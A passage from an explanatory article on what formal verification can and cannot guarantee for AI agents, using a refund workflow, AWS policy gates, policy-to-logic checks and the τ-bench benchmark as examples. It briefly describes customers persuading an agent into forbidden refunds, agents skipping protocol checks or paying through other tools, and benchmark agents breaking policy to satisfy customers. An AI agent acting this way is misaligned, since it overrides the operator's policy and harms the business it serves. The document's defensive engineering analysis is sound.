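# The limits of formal verification for AI systems: what protocol-level proofs cannot guarantee

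## A refund workflow under a model checker, and what a pass establishes

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to establish that a computer system, or the design for one, can behave only in permitted ways. Engineers write a specification, which describes precisely how the system may behave and what properties it must have. They then either prove that the properties hold or run a program that searches for violations. For decades this work cost too much for most commercial software, but language models have made it cheaper. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) considers the technique mainstream and cites one project for which Anthropic's model Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. However, Keles takes little confidence from the claim that a system is "formally verified", because people mean many different things by the phrase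 and such systems can still have bugs.

Formal verification of an AI system may mean a guarantee about its protocol, the rules for who may send, receive, lock or do what, and in which order. Protocols matter more as companies hand work to agents. An agent is a language model that calls software tools over several steps. For example, it might look up an order, issue a payment and then write to the customer. Agents and ordinary programs often work on the same records at the same time, so someone has to design how they take turns. A protocol-level proof is a machine-checked guarantee that such a design can never reach certain bad states. It does not show that an agent decided well or that the running software follows the design. A customer refund is a small enough example to work through by hand.

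### One order, two processes that can pay

A customer asks an online shop for a refund. A support agent reads the request and approves or denies it. If the agent approves, it checks whether the order has already been refunded, and pays if it has not. A second process handles disputes that customers open through their bank. It may start at any moment or never, and it makes the same check before it pays. The shop wants at most one refund per order.

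In the pseudocode below, each labelled line is one step, which runs to its end without interruption. Between steps, either process may go next.

```
paid = 0

agent:
  decide:  approve (go to check)  or  deny (go to denied)
  check:   if paid = 0 go to pay, otherwise go to done
  pay:     paid = paid + 1, go to done

dispute:
  check:   if paid = 0 go to pay, otherwise go to done
  pay:     paid = paid + 1, go to done
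```

Engineers would write this in PlusCal, a notation that looks much like the lines above and translates into the specification language TLA+. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, then runs on the result. The system is modeled as a single global state that changes in indivisible steps. MIT's *Notes for 6.826 lecture 2*, a commentary on a 2015 paper by Amazon engineers, recommends this as the best way to model any system. Here a state consists of the agent's position, the dispute process's position and the number of payments. The agent has five positions (decide, check, pay, done, denied), the dispute process has three, and the number of payments runs from 0 to 2, which makes 45 conceivable combinations.

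The shop's wish becomes an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state: `paid ≤ 1`.

Model checking means searching every reachable state of a finite model for one that breaks a stated property. TLC begins at the starting state, computes every state one step away, then every new state one step further, and continues until it finds no more. For the refund workflow, the first round adds three states, one where the agent has approved, one where the agent has denied, and one where the dispute process has made its check. The next four rounds add four, four, three and one, which brings the total, including the starting state, to 16 reachable states out of the 45. Fifteen satisfy the invariant. The last one found, five steps from the start, violates it because it contains two payments.

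When a checker finds a forbidden state, it prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to that state. Here is one.

| Step | Event | Agent's position | Dispute's position | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | decide | check | 0 |
| 1 | Agent approves | check | check | 0 |
| 2 | Agent checks and finds no payment | pay | check | 0 |
| 3 | Dispute process checks and finds no payment | pay | pay | 0 |
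| 4 | Agent pays | done | pay | 1 |
| 5 | Dispute process pays | done | done | 2 |

Each process followed its instructions and each check gave a true answer, but the answer was out of date by the time the second process acted on it. This is a race condition, and ordinary testing is bad at finding it. A tester who lets one process finish before starting the other sees one payment, whichever goes first. If both processes run to the end, there are thirteen possible runs, counting the agent's two decisions and every order of steps. The six in which both checks come before either payment pay twice. In a real shop the gap between check and payment might last milliseconds, so those six runs could be very rare but still possible.

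Hillel Wayne, who teaches and writes about formal methods, says that a specification lets an engineer verify a property for all runs of an abstraction of the system. Wayne contrasts this with property-based testing, which feeds the real program many generated inputs but examines only a sample of its runs. The refund race shows why checking all runs is useful.

The repair is to make the check and the payment a single step:

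```
check_and_pay:  if paid = 0 then paid = paid + 1, go to done
```

Both processes now use this line in place of the old two. The agent now has four positions and the dispute process has two. The checker finds eight reachable states, none with more than one payment, so it reports no violation and the model passes.

Language models have made this kind of exercise much easier on real code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 use Lean, a proof language, and sometimes TLA+ to formalize the company's own toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced sixteen proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification, accept that the bugs are real and that the workflow is excellent for finding them. But they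 deny that such a run establishes whether the code is correct, and the refund model shows why.

### What the search leaves out

The invariant `paid ≤ 1` is a safety property, a statement that nothing bad ever happens. A system that does nothing satisfies safety properties, so the refund workflow would pass even with the payment step deleted, since zero payments is at most one. To rule that out, the shop also needs a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. For example, it could require that every order whose refund the agent approves eventually receives a payment.

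Liveness takes more care to check. A safety violation shows up after a finite number of steps, like the five in the table, while a liveness violation is a run that continues or halts forever without the good event. TLA+ lets a process halt after any step unless the specification includes a fairness condition, which requires a process that remains able to act to do so eventually. Without one, the refund workflow fails the liveness property because everything can stop after the agent approves a request. With fairness for the agent it passes, because an approved request leads to `check_and_pay`, which either pays or finds that the dispute process has already paid. The dispute process has no fairness condition, so the model allows for it never starting. In a real shop, fairness for the agent assumes that the server restarts, the language model's provider answers, and no request stays in a queue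 forever.

The pass is also limited by the size of the model, which covers one order, one agent and one dispute process. The checker has examined everything within those bounds, so the result there is as certain as a proof. But it gives no direct evidence about a workflow with three processes, or one in which the agent may retry. The bounds can be raised, but the number of states to check grows quickly. If every order has its own agent and dispute process, the first version of the model has 16 states for one order, 256 for two, more than sixteen million for six and about a trillion for ten. Real models contain far more detail per order, so engineers choose small numbers and hope that any mistake in the design shows up there.

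The hope is usually reasonable. MIT's notes explain that Amazon's engineers found model checking far more useful than proof because the search is automatic and most bugs appear in small examples. They add that model checking is less conclusive than a proof but takes much less work. Amazon had by then used TLA+ on ten large systems, with specifications of a few hundred lines, and in every case it had either exposed subtle bugs or given the engineers enough confidence to make aggressive optimizations. But some faults appear only when the numbers are large. If a design labels each claim with a number that returns to zero after 65,535, a model with ten claims will never have two claims that share a label.

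Theorem proving removes the bound. A proof shows that the invariant holds at the start and that any step from a state satisfying it leads to another state satisfying it, so it holds in every reachable state without the need to check each one. In the repaired workflow, the invariant is that `paid` is at most 1. At the start, `paid` is 0. If `paid` is at most 1 before a `check_and_pay` step, the step either raises it from 0 to 1 or leaves it at 1. The argument does not depend on the number of agents, dispute processes or orders, so the result holds for any number of each.

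Most proofs are harder, because a true invariant can be too weak to prove without a stronger statement. Suppose the shop keeps check and payment as two steps but makes each process take a lock first and release it afterwards. This design also never pays twice, but the simple argument fails. A state in which one refund has gone out and a process is ready to pay again satisfies `paid ≤ 1`, and the next step breaks it. The system can never reach that state, but the proof, unlike the search, has no list of reachable states to rule it out. To complete the proof, somebody has to add a stronger statement, for instance that a process at `pay` always holds the lock and that `paid` is then 0.

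Software can do much of the remaining work. As *Modularity for Decidability* explains, the user writes invariants and other annotations, a tool reduces the proof to a set of smaller logical claims, and an automated prover tries to settle each one. When a claim fails, the prover can sometimes produce a counterexample that helps the user correct the annotation. It can also run forever or give no verdict, even on small cases, because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every instance. A checker searching a finite model will always reach a verdict, given enough time and memory. This was a strong argument for model checking when people wrote annotations and proofs by hand, but it is somewhat weaker now that language models write them. Both kinds of result count as protocol-level proofs, but a model checker's pass covers only the model within its bounds, so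 any report of a pass should state them.

### The agent's decision as a free choice

The model represents all of the agent's judgement as one line, `approve or deny`. It leaves out the customer's message, the refund policy and the photograph of a broken kettle. Specification writers call such a line a nondeterministic choice, meaning that the model allows several options and the checker explores all of them. The same construct lets the dispute process start at any time, and it can also represent a lost message or a crashed server.

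In the repaired workflow, the dispute process and an agent that approves every request can together reach six of the eight states. If the agent denies every request, they can reach four. The two sets share the two states in which the agent has yet to decide, and together they include all eight. An agent that always decides correctly under the policy moves among these same states, as does one that decides by coin toss or one that a customer has persuaded to grant a refund the policy forbids. The search has already covered all of these states, so the verdict is the same for each agent.

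A specification describes a set of permitted runs, and any particular agent produces only some of them, so a property that holds for every permitted run also holds for that agent's runs. In the conference talk *How to Find Resilience Bugs in Systems that Don't Exist*, Wayne (2026) recommends "adversarial non-determinism", which means imagining that an opponent makes every choice the specification leaves open and asking whether the design survives. If it does, nobody needs to trust the language model on this point. The shop still pays at most once per order if a newer, worse or manipulated model takes over the support desk, as long as the agent can't bypass the protocol.

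A pass does not show semantic correctness, meaning whether a decision is right given its meaning and the facts. An engineer could try to add this to the model by giving each order another variable, `eligible`, which is true or false from the start, and requiring that the agent never pay on an order for which it is false. The checker then finds a two-step violation in which the agent approves an ineligible order and pays. To remove this counterexample, the engineer may change the first line so that the agent can approve only when `eligible` is true. The model then passes, but the new line assumes what the shop wanted to find out, which is whether the agent approves only eligible orders.

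Whether that assumption is harmless depends on what `eligible` means. If it means the request came within thirty days of delivery, ordinary code can compute it and block the approval when it is false. If it means the goods arrived damaged, somebody has to judge the evidence, and the variable in the model just stands for the correct answer.

### A refund core with a proof

Engineers have verified refund logic in real programs, and they tend to pick the parts that code can compute. *Formal Verification of a Token Sale Launchpad* (Ukhanov, 2025) covers the sale of a digital currency with a cap on total deposits. When deposits exceed the cap, the program returns the excess to buyers. Ukhanov wrote the core logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and built the proof up from facts about integer multiplication and division to currency conversion, time-based discounts and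 the refund itself. One result is that a refund never exceeds the buyer's deposit. This is theorem proving, so the result holds for all amounts, not just a handful of test values. The rule is also pure arithmetic and requires no judgment about whether a buyer deserves the money.

*You Don't Know Jack About Formal Verification*, by Graciolli and Amin, uses an example closer to the online shop, refunds in an e-commerce application. Graciolli and Amin argue that AI has removed the biggest barrier to verification by taking over the work of writing proofs, so developers can now mathematically guarantee critical business rules that they used to only test. The proof covers what they call effect-free logic, the part of a program that computes a result from its inputs and does not interact with anything else. This includes invariants, state transitions and the resolution of conflicting changes. It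 typically excludes the user interface, network calls and database operations, so they accept that a proof of the core does not guarantee end-to-end correctness.

The company Midspiral, where Graciolli works, has built tools of this kind. In lemmafit, which *New open tool* introduced in March 2026, Claude plans the application, writes its logic in a language that supports verification, and works on the proofs until they succeed. The rest of the application uses the verified logic through an interface in TypeScript, a common language for web programs. The code that draws the screen doesn't duplicate any of the rules, which matters because a copy outside the verified core could come to differ from the proved rule.

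In the refund example, the core would be a function that takes an order's current record and an event, such as an approval, and returns the new record and an instruction to pay or not to pay. A Dafny proof could establish that this function never issues a second payment instruction for a record that already shows one. But two servers might each load the record from the database, find no payment, and pass it to a correct copy of the function. Both copies would return an instruction to pay. This is the same race as in the sixteen-state model, but here it occurs outside the verified code. The function's arithmetic and transitions are still correct, but the promise to the shop depends on how the surrounding code reads and writes the database.

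Such a core is still useful. A proof that holds whenever the database performs the read and the write as one step rules out a whole class of errors and leaves engineers one short requirement to test. Midspiral's verified rate limiter is a good model of how to publish that kind of result. Its description in Reservoir, the Lean package index, begins with a familiar flaw: when a limit on requests per minute is counted in fixed windows, a client can use its full allowance just before a window closes and again just after. The verified admission rule prevents this double burst. The documentation states that the clock and the data store's ability to update in one indivisible step are assumed, not proved. `check_and_pay` makes the second of these assumptions about the refund record.

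Checking can also extend beyond the verified code. LemmaScript is a related tool for existing TypeScript programs. In *Making sure that the code AI pushes to the internet is safe*, a Manifund appeal for 10,000 dollars, its developers say that further money would let them go beyond the "functional verified core" and add runtime contracts around its uses. These are checks that run when unverified code calls the verified part. They would catch some misuse as it happens, but they would not prove in advance that it cannot happen.

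### Three conditions for a pass to reach the real system

Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* defines verification in terms of a mathematical specification, the code as written, and assumptions about the environment in which the code runs. Each can differ from what the shop actually has, so the shop can learn something about its real refunds from a pass on the refund model only if the property states what people want, the code and the agents do only what the model allows, and the environment meets the model's assumptions.

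Even a one-line property is easy to get subtly wrong. `paid ≤ 1` counts payments and ignores amounts, so a single refund of ten times the price satisfies it, while two legitimate half-refunds for two damaged items in one order violate it. It also permits a run in which the agent denies the request and the dispute process pays anyway. The shop may intend this, since banks can overrule merchants, or it may find it unacceptable, and no checker can settle which. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, published by a firm that sells verification, concedes that a proof of twenty properties gives no assurance about a twenty-first that nobody wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus argue that because proofs now take less effort to produce, the bottleneck has moved to choosing the specification, abstraction and assumptions. The advice in MIT's notes is to keep the specification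 simple and show that it has further properties one would expect of it, which helps, but a reader still has to notice what is missing.

The second condition concerns everything that acts in the system. If a programmer implements `check_and_pay` as two database calls, the race returns even though the design was sound. Amazon's engineers asked themselves how they knew that their code implemented the verified design, and wrote in the 2015 paper that they did not know. More proof can close this gap. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the company, which develops the Monad blockchain, first proved a model of a balance check correct and only later proved that the C++ function in the product was equivalent to it. No such equivalence proof is available for a language-model agent, because no one can write down in a few hundred lines what it will do.

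In the model, the agent can only approve or deny a refund and, if it approves, perform `check_and_pay`. A real agent with access to a payment tool could skip the check. It could also see an error message after a successful payment and pay again, or use another tool to send the customer a voucher, which `paid` does not count. Instructing the agent in its prompt to follow the protocol makes these actions less likely but does not rule them out. The shop can make the second condition hold by construction if the payment tool performs the check and the payment together and the agent has no other way to pay the customer. The agent can still choose freely between approval and denial, as it does in the model.

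The model also simplifies the environment. The line `paid = paid + 1` treats a payment as something that happens exactly once, at a known moment, with an accurate record. A payment provider reached over a network guarantees none of this. MIT's notes include a specification of ordinary network messaging in which the channel may lose any message at any time and may deliver the same message repeatedly. With such a channel between the shop and the provider, a single correct `check_and_pay` can lead to two transfers, or to none. In the notes' specification of a file, any subset of the writes since the last forced save may survive a crash. If the write recording the refund is lost, the restarted program will find no record of it and pay again.

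Good engineers add such events to the model as further nondeterministic choices. Amazon's specifications covered network failures, disk errors, crashes, restarts, the loss of whole data centres and actions by human operators. For the refund workflow, a modeller would add lost and duplicated payment messages, see the invariant fail, and perhaps fix the design by attaching a key to each payment so that the provider can recognize and ignore repeats. The revised model would pass on the assumption that the provider honours the key for as long as a retry might arrive. The shop can check the provider's documentation for that guarantee and test it with repeated requests. The model still omits refunds that a support manager issues by hand from the provider's website, without the key.

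## Putting a written refund policy into logic: Amazon's policy checks

The repaired refund workflow never pays twice, but it lets the agent approve any request at all. An obvious remedy is to write the shop's refund policy in logic too, and have software check each decision against it. Suppose the policy reads:

> We refund up to the price paid, once per order, if you ask within 30 days of delivery. After 30 days we refund only defective items. Staff may make an exception for a customer who could not reasonably have asked sooner.

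An engineer could turn this into a single formula:

```
refund_allowed =  amount ≤ price_paid
                  and earlier_refunds = 0
                  and (days_since_delivery ≤ 30 or defective or exception)
```

### Computed and judged conditions

Ordinary code can check the amount, the earlier refunds and the days since delivery against the shop's database. These are computed conditions.

The other two are judged conditions. To set `defective`, someone has to look at the photograph of the broken kettle and decide whether the crack is a manufacturing fault or the result of a fall, and whether the customer's account is true. To set `exception`, someone has to decide what is reasonable.

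Suppose a customer asks for a full refund on a 60-dollar kettle 41 days after delivery, and the shop has not refunded the order before. The result then depends entirely on the judged conditions:

| `defective` | `exception` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | allowed |
| false | true | allowed |
| false | false | not allowed |
| unknown | false | undetermined |

The formula gives the right result in every row, but it does not determine which row applies. If the agent believes a false story and sets `defective` to true, the formula returns "allowed" with no error in the logic, because it does not check whether that value is true.

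A shop can replace a condition that requires judgment with one that code can check. For example, it could refund late requests only if the warehouse has recorded a fault. Code can check the record, but an employee still has to judge whether the kettle is faulty. This may be worthwhile, because the employee can inspect the kettle and the agent can't, but customers now have to send the item back first. A condition checked by code can also become unreliable if the agent supplies the data. If the agent types in the number of days since delivery and no code looks it up, the check may rely on a wrong number.

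### Cedar rules in front of the refund tool

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells two products that apply logic to policies like this one. One governs what an agent does and the other checks what the agent tells people, according to *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS article for startups (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026).

The product for actions, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, is a policy gate, meaning ordinary code that checks a proposed tool call against fixed rules before the call runs. The agent's calls go through a gateway that the agent does not control. Engineers write the gateway's rules in Cedar, a language that AWS designed so that automated reasoning tools could analyse it. Each rule states who may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. The gateway checks the user's identity, the tool's name and the values in the call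 against these rules. It allows the call only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example. Only the user John may process refunds, and only refunds of 500 dollars or less. With a placeholder for the gateway's long identifier, the rule is:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
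  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"(the shop's gateway)"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The gateway allows a 120-dollar refund call on John's behalf but blocks a 750-dollar call and any call on behalf of another user. A customer who persuades the agent to issue a 750-dollar refund still won't receive it, because the gateway's check doesn't depend on the conversation. This guarantee holds as long as the refund tool pays exactly the amount in the call and the agent has no other way to pay.

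However, the rule does not match the requirement. A refund of exactly 500 dollars meets "500 dollars or less" but fails `amount < 500`. AWS also offers a tool that converts plain English into Cedar, and when AWS restates this policy for that tool, it writes the limit as "less than $500", which matches the rule but not the original requirement. AWS advises customers to write unambiguous policies and to verify the generated rules. Before deployment, automated reasoning also checks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect, and customers can choose whether AWS rejects a policy with such findings or ignores them. None of those three checks would catch the 500-dollar error, because the rule still allows some refunds and denies others.

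The gate's rules also can't check the delivery date, the price or earlier refunds unless the tool call contains them because, according to AWS, the call's input is the only context a rule can read. Ten calls for 499 dollars on the same order would each satisfy the rule. An engineer could add the number of days since delivery to the tool's inputs and write a rule about it, but then the agent would supply the number. These conditions belong in the refund tool itself, in `check_and_pay`.

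Policy checks work less well for conditions that require judgment, such as whether a product is defective. In a sample test from AWS, a call for a $750 refund gives the reason "Defective product" and should be denied because of the amount. If John's agent sent the same call for $450, the rule above would permit it whether or not the product was defective. A stricter rule could require that reason, but the agent could satisfy it just by writing those words.

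### Checking an answer against the whole policy

Automated Reasoning checks, the product for verifying what an agent tells people, can take in a much longer policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

The system first splits the policy document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into logic as a list of variables and rules, most of them in if-then form. If a rule contains a syntax error, the system sends it back to the model for repair. The system then combines the lists, merging variables that appear to mean the same thing and dropping duplicate rules. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

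Experts can then check the result. The system warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules, and it uses templates to display each rule in simple English. The experts can correct a rule themselves or describe the problem and have a language model fix it. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a list of logical statements all true, generates more test cases from the rules. If an expert disagrees with the outcome of a generated test, the rules contain an error.

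The remaining steps run each time a chatbot answers a question. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the system continues only if all three translations agree in meaning. The solver then tests the conclusion against the rules. Suppose a chatbot tells the customer with the 41-day-old kettle that a full refund is available. The verdict depends on the premises:

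| Verdict | What it means | Premises that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | The kettle is defective and the shop has not refunded it before |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | The kettle works and no exception applies |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | The kettle is defective, with no information about earlier refunds |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with the rules or each other | Delivery took place both 41 days ago and 10 days ago |

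Other verdicts mean that the translations disagree, the rules have no variables for the content of the answer, or the text is too long. The system does not block anything, so the chatbot's developer decides whether to send the answer, have a model rewrite it or pass it to a person.

A solver is especially good at finding combinations of rules that people and language models overlook. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, with a reduced price in the low season, a 40% discount for seniors, a $10 fee for processing the discount and a 10% tax. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season visit, and a chatbot says it is not. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, so the reply looks right, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and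 Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted it. The solver found that the senior could get in for about $35.34 by using $15 worth of credits, despite the smaller discount.

The park example depends only on numbers and published rules. In the kettle example, the "Valid" verdict in the table also depends on the premise that the kettle is defective, which comes from the customer's message. If the customer dropped the kettle, the verdict is still "Valid", because the check shows only that the answer follows from the policy and the customer's story, which nobody has verified.

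### How often the checks approve a wrong answer

An and colleagues tested the system on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and produced 186 that the system should not approve, mostly by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory answers. They ran each of the 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no expert had vetted.

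The headline result is a "soundness" above 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. The system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. A system that never approved anything would score 100%, and they acknowledge that the measure is incomplete on its own. They chose it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved.

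| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558 possible) | Correct approvals (of 1,131 possible) | Share of approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |
| One Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |
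| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 1 | 75 | 98.7% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received a "Valid" verdict. According to the published results, 94.4% of the "Valid" verdicts on this test were correct, so about one in eighteen was wrong. Buliani and colleagues, however, tell startups that more than 99% were correct on this dataset.

The comparison with language-model judges is also closer than it looks from the headline, because most of the Amazon system's advantage in this test came from approving fewer answers. The single Claude judge made almost five times as many wrong approvals, but it also approved more than three and a half times as many correct answers. With the same number of approvals but the Claude judge's error rate, Amazon's system would have made about 13 wrong approvals, only three more than it actually made.

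This caution may suit a bank or a hospital, where a wrong approval can do much more harm than a delay. But the system approved only 15% of the correct answers, so the rest have to be handled another way. One option is to have a language model revise the answer using the solver's feedback. On vetted policies from six businesses, this raised the share of "Valid" answers from 9% to 46% in three rounds, as judged by the same system. Many of the gains came from "Satisfiable" answers, where the feedback includes one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. For the kettle, the revised answer might be "yes, if the item is defective and we have not refunded it before". That answer is better, but an agent still needs to know whether both conditions are true before it pays the refund.

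Buliani and colleagues estimate that checking 100,000 chatbot answers a month against one policy would cost $13.60, compared with $80,000 for human reviewers. That saving depends on the check replacing the reviewers entirely. If half of the answers were unapproved and still went to a person, the reviewers would cost $40,000.

### Vetting an airline's refund rules

The best evidence on translating a policy into logic comes from a smaller study in the same paper. An and colleagues formalized the refund policy of the airline Ryanair twice, once automatically and once with several hours of human work, and tested both versions on 62 statements and answers, 44 of which were correct.

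The automatic version approved 11 correct answers and two wrong ones. The vetted version approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. But only 18 items should have failed, and a system that wrongly approved one in ten such items would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while revising the rules.

The reviewers' findings about the policy itself may be more valuable. The policy offered a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but it was unclear whether passengers who took the delayed flight could claim it. It covered a death before the day of travel but did not specify what happens if someone dies on the day. A human agent might settle these points differently from one call to the next without noticing. Someone writing a formula must choose one interpretation or ask the policy's owner, and can do so before any customer receives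 a wrong answer.

The solver also exposed a conflict between two rules from different parts of the document. In simplified notation:

```
if flight_operated and not passenger_travelled then not refund_eligible
if denied_boarding then refund_eligible
```

When an airline denies a passenger boarding and the flight leaves without them, one rule makes the passenger ineligible for a refund and the other makes them eligible, so the solver returned "Impossible" and listed both rules. Denied boarding was clearly meant to be an exception, and a reviewer could add it to the general rule. But the solver could detect the conflict only because both rules had been translated into logic. If the language model had skipped the paragraph on denied boarding, the solver would have found no contradiction, and the system would have marked a correct answer "Invalid", citing the general rule.

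### How well language models turn English into logic

These checks all depend on the translation from English into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this translation as the field's bottleneck. The survey covers 38 studies, published from 2022 to 2026, on how engineers specify, verify and enforce safety rules for language-model agents. Fifteen concern verification and only eight concern specification. According to the survey, no existing approach provides sound and complete guarantees while also working at large scale, preserving the rules' meaning and keeping agents useful.

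Two ranges in the survey suggest that translation is very unreliable, though both need context. Between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. For temporal logic, which expresses statements such as "every approved refund is eventually paid", the range was 44.4% to 86.11%.

The PDDL figures come from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which includes tasks such as stacking blocks and moving balls between rooms. It uses an algorithm to test whether two PDDL descriptions represent the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced readable PDDL 96.1% of the time and a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of its descriptions matched the task. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a small open model, after extra training. Many errors arose because the models described a familiar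 version of the task instead of the one in the prompt. A model formalizing a refund policy could likewise write the rule that most shops have instead of the one in the policy.

The temporal-logic figures are older still. For *nl2spec* (2023), Cosler, Hahn and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate and collected 36. OpenAI's Codex translated 16 of them (44.4%) correctly at the first attempt, and the figure rose to 86.11% after people corrected parts of the translations. At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. One said that whenever *a* holds, *b* "must hold in the next two steps". The expert meant that *b* should hold now or one step later, the tool's translation required it exactly two steps later, and many readers would choose a different reading from either.

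Dantas and colleagues have little confidence in the PDDL range. They rated their main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine for the certainty of evidence, and gave this one the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to be substantially different. Seven of their nine main claims received that rating. They did not rate the temporal-logic range. One person selected the studies, and in a later check three of the researchers found eleven relevant papers that the survey had missed.

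More recent models do much better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right, or 98.3% when the prompt included a worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six models were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. The remaining errors came from ambiguous wording and from gaps in the formal description of the game.

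Translation into temporal logic has improved as well. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software projects. GPT-5.2 was right on 83% of first attempts, Gemini 3 Pro on 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 75%. The survey's ranges are therefore mostly out of date, at least for short, self-contained descriptions.

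A refund policy is harder in some ways because it contains amounts and deadlines, and Rosa and colleagues found that problems with numbers and time were still difficult. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reproduced the reference version in only 7% to 25% of these cases, although 93% to 100% of their output passed the automatic checks. A description can differ from the reference and still be correct, but typical errors included missing starting values and missing goals such as minimizing cost. One of the automatic checks was a language model that compared the formal version with the English. In an audit of 24 outputs from experiments with GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model, this check agreed with human reviewers only 13 times.

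A translator also has to connect the words of a policy to the right variables in the shop's systems. "Damaged" might refer to the item, the packaging or a claim against the courier, each with its own field in the database. *GinSign* (2025) reports that in three test settings, an earlier tool, Lang2LTL, wrote formulas with the right logical structure every time but the right variables in only 74%, 59% and 39% of cases. Buliani and colleagues consider clear descriptions of the variables the most important factor in the accuracy of Amazon's checks.

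### A wrong rule, applied every time

Dantas and colleagues point out that a sound checker gives false assurance when its formula is wrong. Its report of no violation is correct for that formula, but nothing in the output shows that the policy's author meant something else.

The requirement that gave Newcomb and Ochoa's models the most trouble shows how easily this can happen. It allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were right. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but did nothing to prevent it when one did. The same mistake is easy to make with a refund policy. Suppose a shop gives refunds except on final-sale items, and a model translates this as:

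```
if not final_sale then refund_allowed
```

This rule gives the right result for every ordinary item but places no restriction on final-sale items. If an agent refunds one, the "if" part is false, so the rule as a whole is true and the checker finds no violation. The shop also needs the rule `if final_sale then not refund_allowed`.

Comparing several translations gives limited protection here, because the models in the study tended to make the same mistake. Concrete test cases are more likely to help, because anyone who works at the shop can judge them without reading a formula. For example, the solver can generate a case in which a customer receives a refund on a final-sale item, and a reviewer can say whether the policy permits it. With well over a thousand rules, though, reviewers will see only a small fraction of the possible cases.

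Once someone finds the error, it is easier to correct in a logical rule than in a language model. The wrong rule has treated every final-sale customer the same way, so the shop can search its records for all of them, and one new line corrects every later decision. A language model that rereads the policy in each conversation may answer the same question inconsistently, and changing its prompt may not fix every case. The shop therefore has good reason to put final-sale status, deadlines and amounts into rules. Someone still has to inspect the broken kettle before any rule can use the result.

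## Agents that finish the task and break the policy: the τ-bench experiments

A shop that writes its refund policy only in plain English depends on its agent to read and follow it. τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench", for tool, agent and user) measures how reliably agents do this. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. According to *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of the latest version, the benchmark has since become the de facto standard. In many of the recorded failures, the agent breaks the policy by doing what the customer asked and receives no error message.

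### A simulated airline desk

In each task, one language model plays a customer with a scripted request and another is the agent under test. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read or change a database. The airline version has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of its tools only read data, and six change it, for example by cancelling a reservation. A retail version has 115 tasks about orders, returns and exchanges.

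*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept both versions and added a telephone-support desk where the customer also has tools. The customer can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone when the agent asks. The airline tasks still work as before, and most of the experiments on policy violations use them.

A program grades each conversation after it ends. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many language models, runs the airline tasks continuously and explains the grading in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*. Every task comes with a reference solution, which lists the correct tool calls and any text that the agent must tell the customer. The program carries out the reference calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. Then it searches the agent's messages for the required text:

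```
score = database_matches × required_text_present
```

Each factor is 0 or 1, so there is no partial credit. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly downgraded five business-class reservations but told the customer that this saved $14,965. The correct figure was $23,553, so the run scored zero.

### One forbidden cancellation

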